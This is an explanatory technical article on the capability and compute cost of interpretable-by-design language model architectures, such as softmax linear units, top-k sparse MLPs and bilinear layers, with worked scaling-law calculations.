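# The capability cost of building frontier AI models with interpretable architectures

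## What interpretable design means and how its cost is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections, and training then sets billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, and a person cannot see it by inspecting the weights. Most research on this problem tries to work out the procedure after the network has been trained. A smaller body of work builds models that are interpretable by design, meaning that their architecture is changed so that they compute with parts a person can read.

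The usual objection to interpretable models is that they perform worse. The interpretability tax is the extra compute an interpretable design needs, or the capability it loses, compared with an ordinary model. Its size affects whether such designs remain research tools or could replace the architectures in commercial use. The same experiment can show a small or large tax depending on what the comparison holds fixed, so estimates need care.

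### Transformers and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of blocks, each of which reads from it and adds to it. Within a block, attention carries information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up content from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get the activations of many neurons, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Finally, it multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability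 for every possible next token.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats these vectors as sums of features. A feature is a direction that represents something, such as French text or a closing quotation mark. Few features in language models seem to have a neuron to themselves, which makes the models harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

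*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The dot product of a stored vector with the red vector gives a reading of how much red it holds, and the other colours are read the same way. Pure red gives a reading of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and a ReLU discards the negative readings, leaving the right answer. Red and green together make the vector (1/2, √3/2), with readings of 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both colours can still be identified, but at half strength. Adding blue gives (0, 0), which is also the code for no colour at all. Different mixtures of partial amounts can also have the same vector. For example, a dark red with a third of full red has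 the same vector as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once.

The axes of this small space are hard to interpret. The first number rises with red and falls with green or blue; the second rises with green and falls with blue. If the two numbers were neurons, both would be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, and someone examining them one at a time would not find a neuron that represents only red. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one recognisable concept.

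Packing more features than dimensions causes much less interference in larger spaces. When n unit vectors share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This bound is 1/2 for the triangle, but roughly 1/√d when features far outnumber dimensions, or under 0.02 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small negative bias before the ReLU can filter out interference of that size. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with well-spread directions, such a readout recovers any set of up to order √d active features, and most random sets of up to order d/log n.

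Networks learn these arrangements through ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, the model kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Features that overlap in the activations also create spurious connections in the weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the whole network.

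### Why readability should cost something

A network that must give every feature its own dimension can represent only two of three colours in two dimensions. Language contains many rare features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with modest public profiles, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Superposition lets a model store such facts using little of its capacity, and they conclude that a model with superposition probably performs like a monosemantic model with considerably more neurons.

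A more general argument leads to the same conclusion. If the readable networks of a given size are a subset of all networks of that size, the best readable network cannot be better than the best network overall. Ordinary training searches the whole set for low loss and produces networks that use superposition, which suggests that readable networks are usually worse. This is not proof, because training does not find the best network, and a constraint could in principle lead it to a better one than it would otherwise find.

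*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured how superposition affects loss in a toy model. It varied superposition at a given width using weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights. Models with more superposition had lower loss. With strong superposition, loss fell in inverse proportion to width over a wide range of data. With almost none, it depended on how much of the data consisted of features the model had no room for. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^1.2, theory predicts that doubling the width cuts loss by about 13% with almost no superposition and by half with strong superposition. The paper also found strong superposition in all four families of open language models it examined. The toy model has no attention and uses no text, so the figures do not carry over to a real transformer, but they give a reason to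 worry that the capability cost of interpretable design might grow with scale.

All of this concerns models of fixed size. Elhage and colleagues point out that developers are limited by computation, not by the number of neurons. If a model used computation only for its active neurons, developers could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more computation, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. Existing hardware does not fully allow this. Most of the disagreement about the capability cost is over whether any architecture comes close enough, which is an empirical question.

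### Post-hoc and by-design interpretability

Post-hoc methods decode superposition in an ordinarily trained model instead of removing it. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the model's activations. It approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which may have many times more entries than the vector has dimensions. The method does not affect the model's performance, but it has some reconstruction error, and nobody knows in advance how large the dictionary should be.

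*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Association for Computational Linguistics, distinguishes the two approaches by causal necessity. It counts a method as intrinsic if its readable components lie "on the critical computation path", so that changing them changes the output. An SAE, as normally used, fails this test because the model runs the same without it. Splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the model makes its features affect the output, but it also produces a different and usually somewhat worse model.

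The test is not enough on its own, because every neuron in an ordinary transformer lies on the causal path, and that does not make it readable. A readable part may also carry only some of the information behind a prediction. Several designs route information through both named concepts and an unlabelled side channel that protects performance. The survey counts these hybrids as intrinsic, at some loss of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, so it matters how much of each prediction passes through the readable route. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) measures this share for Steerling-8B, a concept-based model from Guide Labs.

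### Weight, activation and expert sparsity

Many interpretable designs rely on sparsity, which can mean three different things. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, and so 4 million weights.

Weight sparsity removes connections by setting most weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models in which as few as about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. That would leave the example layer with 4,000 connections, an average of one per neuron, which a person could trace by hand. The aim is to make circuits small, where a circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour.

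Activation sparsity leaves the connections in place and limits how many neurons can be nonzero on any one token. With a limit of 1 in 4, as in the same OpenAI models, 1,000 of the 4,000 neurons can be active on one token and a different 1,000 on the next. This makes it easier to tell what a neuron responds to, though each neuron may still draw on every input.

Expert sparsity skips whole blocks of neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer might divide the 4,000 neurons into eight sub-networks of 500, with a router that picks two for each token. The layer then computes 1,000 neurons and skips the other 3,000, but each expert is as dense internally as an ordinary layer, with nearly all its weights nonzero. This kind of sparsity saves computation most easily because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly and gain little from scattered zeros. Weight-sparse models lack this advantage,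 and their developers call them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy".

### What a comparison holds fixed

The usual measure of capability is loss. The model predicts each token of a held-out text, and loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

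Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the scaling law as

L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and C₀ is a reference budget. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, while A and γ are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The formula assumes a good split of the budget between parameters and training tokens, and that each token takes about six FLOPs per parameter.

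The simplest measure of the capability cost is the gap in loss between an interpretable model and an ordinary dense model of equal size. Other comparisons hold training compute or the cost of running the finished model equal. The choice of comparison can change even the direction of the effect. When the OpenAI group held the total number of parameters fixed and made the weights sparser, capability fell and interpretability rose. When they held the number of nonzero weights fixed and increased the total number of parameters, both improved. Counting only nonzero weights would therefore make sparsity appear to have no capability cost, even though the hardware still spends compute on the zeros.

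Looped transformers show the opposite distortion. They apply the same block of layers several times, so in a comparison at equal size they use more compute than dense models. Chen and colleagues cite work in which looped models beat dense ones at matched parameters and data, but that work did not establish an advantage when model size and data were jointly optimised for compute. The concept module in the Guide Labs models raises a similar difficulty that changes with scale, since it makes up about 89% of all parameters at 10 million and about 4% at 8 billion.

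Models that take the same compute to train can also differ in how much they need to run. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens uses the same training compute as one with 20 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but the larger model needs about twice the compute for every token it generates. An interpretable design could therefore be cheap to train but too expensive to offer as a product to many users.

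The compute multiplier turns the comparison round and fixes the loss. For an interpretable design it is

M(L) = C_interpretable(L) / C_dense(L)

where each C is the training compute that the design needs to reach loss L. A multiplier of 2 means twice the compute for the same result. Research on efficiency usually reports the inverse ratio, since it concerns improvements: in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute for a given loss has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2. On that scale, a design with a multiplier of 2 has a gain of one half.

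### From a loss gap to a multiplier

Many studies of interpretable designs report only a loss gap, so comparing them requires a conversion. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive transformers, the kind that predict one token after another, and found that the best achievable loss was proportional to C^(−0.060). Suppose an interpretable model trained with compute C ends with a loss 1% above the dense model's. The dense architecture would have reached that higher loss with some smaller budget C′, where (C′/C)^(−0.060) = 1.01. Solving for the ratio gives

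C/C′ = 1.01^(1/0.060) ≈ 1.18

The interpretable model used 1.18 times the compute that its result required. Because the exponent is so small, modest percentages turn into large bills:

| Loss above the dense model | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.09 |
| 1% | 1.18 |
| 2% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 4.9 |

The exponent's 90% interval, from 0.058 to 0.062, moves the compute multiplier for a 1% loss gap only between 1.17 and 1.19. Omitting a loss floor matters more. A pure power law implies that loss can fall to zero, but when the same researchers included a floor in their fit, they estimated it at 1.857 nats. Compute can reduce only the loss above the floor, so a fixed gap becomes a larger fraction of that reducible loss as a model approaches the floor.

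With a loss floor E, the multiplier for a gap of δ nats is ((L + δ − E)/(L − E))^(1/γ), where L is the dense model's loss. Take δ = 0.03 and, for illustration, γ = 0.15. At a dense loss of 3.0 the multiplier is 1.19, close to the simple conversion. At 2.2 it is 1.75, and at 2.0 it is about 3.6, where the simple conversion would give 1.28. The simple conversion is therefore reasonable near the losses of small experimental models but too low for the strongest models. The floor is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. With γ held at 0.15, the multiplier at a loss of 2.2 ranges from 1.3 to 2.0 across that interval.

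Small gaps also have to be larger than the random variation between runs. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) repeated their 217-million-parameter runs with three random seeds in *LeRoPE*, a study of how transformers encode word order. Their gap of 0.0066 nats was three to seven times the spread between seeds, so a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 nats between single runs of that size would mean little.

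### Constant and growing multipliers

Whether a multiplier measured on small models holds for large ones depends on which constants of the scaling law the design changes. Suppose the dense and interpretable designs share the floor E and the exponent γ and differ only in their coefficients, A for dense and A′ for interpretable. Setting their losses equal gives M = (A′/A)^(1/γ), which does not depend on the loss, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) also derives this result for architectures with common exponents. If the interpretable design has a smaller exponent, M grows without limit as loss approaches the floor.

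If the multiplier stays constant, the loss gap shrinks with scale. With γ = 0.15, a constant multiplier of 1.5 keeps the reducible part of the loss about 6% higher, which is a gap of 0.06 nats when that part is 1 nat and just over 0.01 nats when it is 0.2 nats. A narrowing gap between two loss curves is therefore no evidence that the multiplier is falling, and a gap that stays the same in nats as scale increases means that the multiplier is rising.

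Most changes to an architecture appear to alter only the coefficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared early and modern versions of the transformer and found nearly identical exponents. The exception was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy loss target, 29 times as much at a harder one, and about 77 times as much when the trend was extrapolated to 2017 training budgets. Measuring the difference only on the smallest models would therefore have understated it about tenfold. A difference can also shrink as models grow. The advantage that Karypis and colleagues found fell from about 1.07 at 52 million parameters to between 1.03 and 1.04 at the larger sizes.

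Tuning can hide or create such trends. Chen and colleagues found that one of their modifications improved the exponent, but the improvement vanished when they trained the modified model with settings chosen for the standard transformer. An interpretable design may look worse than it is if it is trained with its baseline's settings, and it will look better than it is if the baseline is carelessly tuned.

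For a leading laboratory, how a design's compute multiplier changes with scale matters more than its value at small scale. In the strongest design that Chen and colleagues tested, the advantage over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20, or about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute. If an interpretable design's compute penalty grew in the same way, the design would need 1.3 times the compute of a standard transformer in a small academic experiment and about 2.4 times at 10^25 FLOPs, which Chen and colleagues take as the budget of a modern training run. A design with a constant multiplier of 1.3 would look the same in the small experiment but would still need only 1.3 times the compute at 10^25 FLOPs.

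## Sparse neurons: softmax linear units and top-k MLPs

One way to discourage superposition is to let only a few neurons in each MLP layer be strongly active on any token. A feature spread thinly over many neurons then has little effect, so training favors giving important features their own neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first large test of this idea. It changed the activation function in the MLP layers of transformers as large as about 50 billion parameters and kept nearly everything else the same.

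### How a softmax linear unit works

In a standard MLP layer, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The common GeLU function, for example, is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a gate between 0 and 1. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the neurons. The softmax raises e to the power of each input and divides each result by the total. The gates add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall.

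For four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 114.6, gives gates of 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying the inputs by these gates gives outputs of about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024), which raises the ratio of strong to weak activations from 4 to about 80.

SoLU also shrinks features that are spread across neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former length.

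### Performance and readability

On their own, softmax linear units (SoLU) made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. With the number of training tokens held fixed, a SoLU model therefore used roughly 1.4 to 2 times the compute of an ordinary model that performed equally well. One would expect such a loss if ordinary models rely on superposition.

The researchers then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. This addition removed almost the whole performance penalty. In models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, SoLU with LayerNorm performed like a baseline 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Most losses were within 0.01 nats of the baseline's, on totals between 1.6 and 3 nats, and training slowed by less than 1%. Benchmark results were similar,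 although SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

Members of the team rated whether neurons were interpretable in models of five sizes. At each size, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline, without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard.

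In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, chance could easily produce a nine-point gap, so this is weak evidence of any benefit at 50 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two, so some of the gain probably came from the normalisation.

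### Features hidden by normalisation

The LayerNorm may have restored performance by allowing superposition again. For example, a weak feature spread over two of four neurons might have inputs of (1, 1, 0, 0), which SoLU reduces to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Strong inputs of (4, 4, 0, 0) become about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns both results into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the rest of the network receives the same signal. The researchers read the activations before LayerNorm, where the weak pattern is less than a fifth as strong as the other.

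Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that SoLU layers contain two kinds of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are active. Other features remain spread across neurons and have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

They tested this on a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded, but hidden features would produce this result.

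Someone could find clear meanings for most of the visible neurons and wrongly conclude that they understood the layer, while features essential to the model's performance sat in activations too small to notice. An openly unreadable model would not give that false confidence. "Softmax Linear Units" calls SoLU a "double-edged sword" for this reason, and says the hidden features may be harder to study than those of an ordinary model. It still judges SoLU an improvement, because the researchers could understand many more neurons, particularly in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress.

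The final design's near-zero performance loss is therefore poor evidence that a model can have monosemantic neurons without performing worse. The earlier version, which resisted superposition, lost a good deal of performance, and the final design probably recovered it by allowing superposition again.

A note added later to "Softmax Linear Units" is more pessimistic about the paper's rating method. A neuron's strongest activations can share one meaning while its weaker ones do not. This is more likely in a design that optimises for clean strong activations.

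### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Anthropic then moved away from architectural solutions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues used a toy model to explain why training favours neurons that respond to more than one feature. The model has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The team concluded that architectural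 changes could not make language models fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

Their example has four features and one neuron. With a neuron for each feature, the model could predict all four tokens perfectly and would gain nothing by merging features. Language has too many rare features for any practical layer to give each one its own neuron, but a wider layer should reduce the benefit of merging. The next designs combine strict sparsity with much greater width.

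### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a top-k MLP, which keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets all the others to exactly zero:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

V_in and V_out are the layer's two weight matrices. A second setting, M, gives the number of neurons as a multiple of the width of the residual stream, which is 256 in these models. The main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so each layer has 8,192 neurons and uses at most 8 of them on any token. Top-k sets the other activations to zero, so no later step can recover them, whereas SoLU only shrinks weak activations, which a later step can enlarge again. Superposition can still exist in the residual stream, because the outputs of 8,192 neurons share its 256 dimensions and their directions must overlap.

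The researchers scored readability automatically. For each of 100 random neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. The neuron was active on 10 of them, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
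| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, M = 4, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, M = 32 | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse, M = 32 | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The dense model of equal width scored only 0.667, so most of the improvement comes from the sparsity. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also scored explanations automatically and found that changing the activation function could raise scores.

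Like the SoLU ratings, the score underrepresents weak activations, because the active test examples were chosen in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. The published neuron profiles suggest that this matters. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:", but it also fires, at about a tenth of that strength, on the "It" of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes the general point that a unit can pass one test of having a single meaning and fail another.

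Single predictions can also be traced to small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with 98% probability. With all but 11 MLP neurons switched off, it kept about 95% of that probability. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept as much, and the median size was 12. However, a small circuit is not always the whole explanation. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but switching them off left 90% of its probability in place, which implies that other neurons could also produce it.

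Because the model's true units are known, it can also be used to test post-hoc tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's outputs and gave it the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a true neuron's output direction and the closest learned feature was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Post-hoc tools recovered the model's units imperfectly even in favourable conditions, which is an argument for accepting some loss of capability to have readable units from the start.

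### Whether extra width pays for sparsity

The price of sparsity in these models is width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with seven values of M and five settings of K, including no limit, and fitted the loss with

L(M, K) = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Loss falls as the width M or the number of active neurons K rises, but it is more sensitive to M. If K shrinks by some factor, M has to grow by about that factor to the power of 0.4 to keep loss constant. For example, cutting K eightfold, from 64 to 8, requires 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the width. The paper concludes that moderate extra width can offset extreme sparsity.

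That figure compares two sparse models, but a developer deciding whether to adopt the design would start from a dense model, which has many more active neurons than a model with K = 64. The sparse model with M = 32 has a loss of 1.466 nats, and the dense model that matches it has M = 4, so sparsity required eight times the width, not 2.3 times. The formula gives a similar answer. If all 1,024 neurons of the dense model count as active, K falls 128-fold, and 128^0.4 is about 7.

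Making the MLP eight times wider gives it eight times as many weights, and eight times the computation if the hardware treats the layer as dense. Software that skipped the zeros could avoid nearly all the work of the second matrix, since only eight of its columns matter for each token. It would still have to multiply the first matrix in full to find the eight largest neurons, so at inference the MLP would need about four times as much computation per token as the dense model's MLP. According to the paper, mixture-of-experts models expand their width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in computation. But their routers pick experts before computing any neurons, whereas this design has to compute every neuron before choosing which to keep.

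The fit's error is also large relative to such small effects. At M = 32 and K = 8, the fit predicts a loss of about 1.44, roughly 0.025 nats below the measured value, while the predicted effect of going from K = 64 to K = 8 at that width is about 0.044 nats. Very wide layers also waste capacity. At M = 64 and K = 8, about 23% of the neurons almost never fired.

All 35 models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The formula has no term for the size of the rest of the model, so it cannot predict whether a larger transformer would need more or less than eight times the width. The paper acknowledges that the models' neurons represent simple narrative patterns and that models of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. SoLU's benefit was large at 12 billion parameters and uncertain at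 50 billion, so readable neurons in a small model trained on children's stories are weak evidence that a commercial model's neurons would be readable.

### Top-k sparsity in larger models

Experiments on larger models show that the amount of capability lost depends heavily on where the sparsity is applied. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the output of whole layers, leaving only 64 of up to 2,048 numbers in the hidden state nonzero in all but the last two layers. The results show a large loss of capability, although the paper describes the trade-off as favourable. In the biggest model, with 24 layers, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose from 9.33 to 11.63, a gap of 0.22 nats. By the simple conversion, that is a compute multiplier of nearly 5. A dense model with only 8 layers had a lower perplexity, 11.22. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a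 set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%.

The gap also widened with depth, from 0.09 nats at 8 layers to 0.17 at 16 and 0.22 at 24, which suggests a rising multiplier. *Q-Sparse* (2024), which used a different form of activation sparsity, found instead that the gap in loss narrowed with size in models from 300 million to 7 billion parameters. The gap would narrow even under a constant multiplier.

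Restricting sparsity to the MLP neurons and using little computation to choose the active ones works better. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in which about 8% of MLP neurons are active on each token. A small predictor uses part of the input to identify those neurons before the layer does the rest of its computation. Together with sparse attention, this cut the computation per token by a factor of 2.5 with almost no loss in quality. In shorter training runs, ordinary top-k with the same share of active neurons differed only in lacking the predictor, but lost much more quality. However, 8% is still about 1,100 neurons per layer, far more than the eight in the Sparse Transformer. The project aimed at efficiency and did not test whether the neurons were readable.

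The design in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) comes closer to combining extreme sparsity with little loss of capability. It treats each neuron as a separate expert and picks eight at a time from a very large pool. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries from two short lists, so choosing among a million neurons requires only about two thousand scores. The selected neurons have no activation function, and adding one raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the design achieved better perplexity than dense layers for the same training compute. By that measure it lost no capability, although it needs memory for many more parameters.

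Schug tested readability only on a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Tokens with related roles, such as characters' names and pronouns, tended to select similar groups of neurons. This shows some order in how the model uses the groups, but not that each neuron has one meaning. The largest training run in the comparison used 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than a millionth of the 10^25 used in a modern training run.

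## Bilinear and gated layers

Sparse layers can make single neurons easier to interpret, but a researcher still has to run the model on text to find out what each neuron responds to. Bilinear layers use simpler arithmetic, so a researcher can work out from the weights alone which combinations of inputs produce a given output, though they don't make neurons more monosemantic. They differ from the MLP layers in many leading language models by only a single function.

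### From SwiGLU to a bilinear layer

A gated linear unit has three weight matrices instead of an MLP layer's usual two, and it multiplies two lists of neuron values together before producing its output. The most common form is SwiGLU:

SwiGLU(x) = D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx)

The matrices L and R each turn the input x into a list with one number per neuron. The layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙), and D turns the products into the layer's output. Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so it works as a soft on-off switch. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

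Removing the swish leaves a bilinear layer:

Bilinear(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

This layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output. But its only nonlinear operation is multiplying pairs of numbers, which linear algebra can handle exactly.

### Reading a layer from its weights

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes the layer push its output in a direction u, such as the direction that makes the word "good" more likely. Neuron a computes (l_a · x)(r_a · x), where l_a and r_a are its rows in L and R. In matrix form this is xᵀ(l_a r_aᵀ)x. The output along u is a weighted sum of these terms, with a weight c_a for each neuron that depends only on D and u:

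u · Bilinear(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ c_a l_a r_aᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of Q gives the effect of the product of inputs i and j, and Q does not depend on x. In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron's term also contains the factor sigmoid(l_a · x), which depends on x, so no fixed Q exists. Explaining such a layer from its weights requires a method that learns a decomposition after training, such as the one in Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*.

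Because the order of multiplication makes no difference, averaging Q with its transpose leaves the output unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, so

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. The layer measures how well the input matches the pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. If only a few eigenvalues are large, Q is approximately low-rank, and a person has only a few patterns to examine.

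A layer with two inputs and one neuron shows how this works. Let x₁ be 1 when the current word is a negation such as "not", and let x₂ be 1 when the context points towards a negative word such as "bad". The neuron has l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), so its output is x₁x₂, which makes "good" more likely only when both conditions hold. The matrix Q has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its symmetric version has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The output is therefore

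¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two terms cancel when only one input is active, and the result is 1 − 0 = 1 when both are. A researcher who had only the weights could tell that the neuron is an AND gate. However, each eigenvector mixes both inputs, so neither eigenvector stands for a single concept. Squaring also discards signs, so the input (−1, −1) gives the same output as (1, 1).

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) used the same property to extend circuit analysis to MLP layers. An earlier mathematical framework described a small transformer as a sum of paths from its input tokens to its predictions, but covered only models without MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In a model with one attention layer followed by a bilinear layer, the bilinear layer's contribution splits into four kinds of term, each a product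 of two factors. Both factors can come directly from the current token, both can arrive through attention from other tokens, or one can come from each source, in either order. For example, a term might combine "not", carried forward by attention, with the current word "very".

Sharkey also showed that a bilinear layer's response to several features is the sum of its responses to every pair, so a person can study the pairs separately and add up the results. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. Sharkey wrote out the full expression only for a one-layer model, and that expression takes the attention patterns as given because a softmax still computes them.

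### Image classifiers and small language models

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested how readable the eigenvectors are in trained models. They began with a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits and computed a matrix Q for each digit. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping a few eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all the accuracy. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Models from separate training runs had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

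A public interpretability challenge provided a harder test with a known answer. Contestants had to work out the hidden rule that an image classifier had learned, which was whether an image resembled one particular "1" or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, and its one large positive eigenvector computed the rule. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

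The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design adversarial masks without running the model. Adding one of these patterns to an image makes the model misread it. A mask designed to make the model read other digits as a 3 did not resemble a 3, yet it lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions of itself. In a model trained without added noise, the eigenvectors revealed overfitting to pixels near the edge of the image that were active in fewer than 1% of samples, and a mask confined to those pixels also worked. These attacks are good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the model computes.

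Language models are harder to analyze, because in a deep model a researcher has no obvious output direction u to start from. Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters. Their analysis therefore depended on data and a post-hoc tool.

They then found a circuit like the AND gate above. Its output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never", and made positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. The feature's strongest interactions paired negation features with features that predict negative words, and neither kind had much effect alone. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as in the example. An approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. The researchers acknowledge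 that they cherry-picked this circuit.

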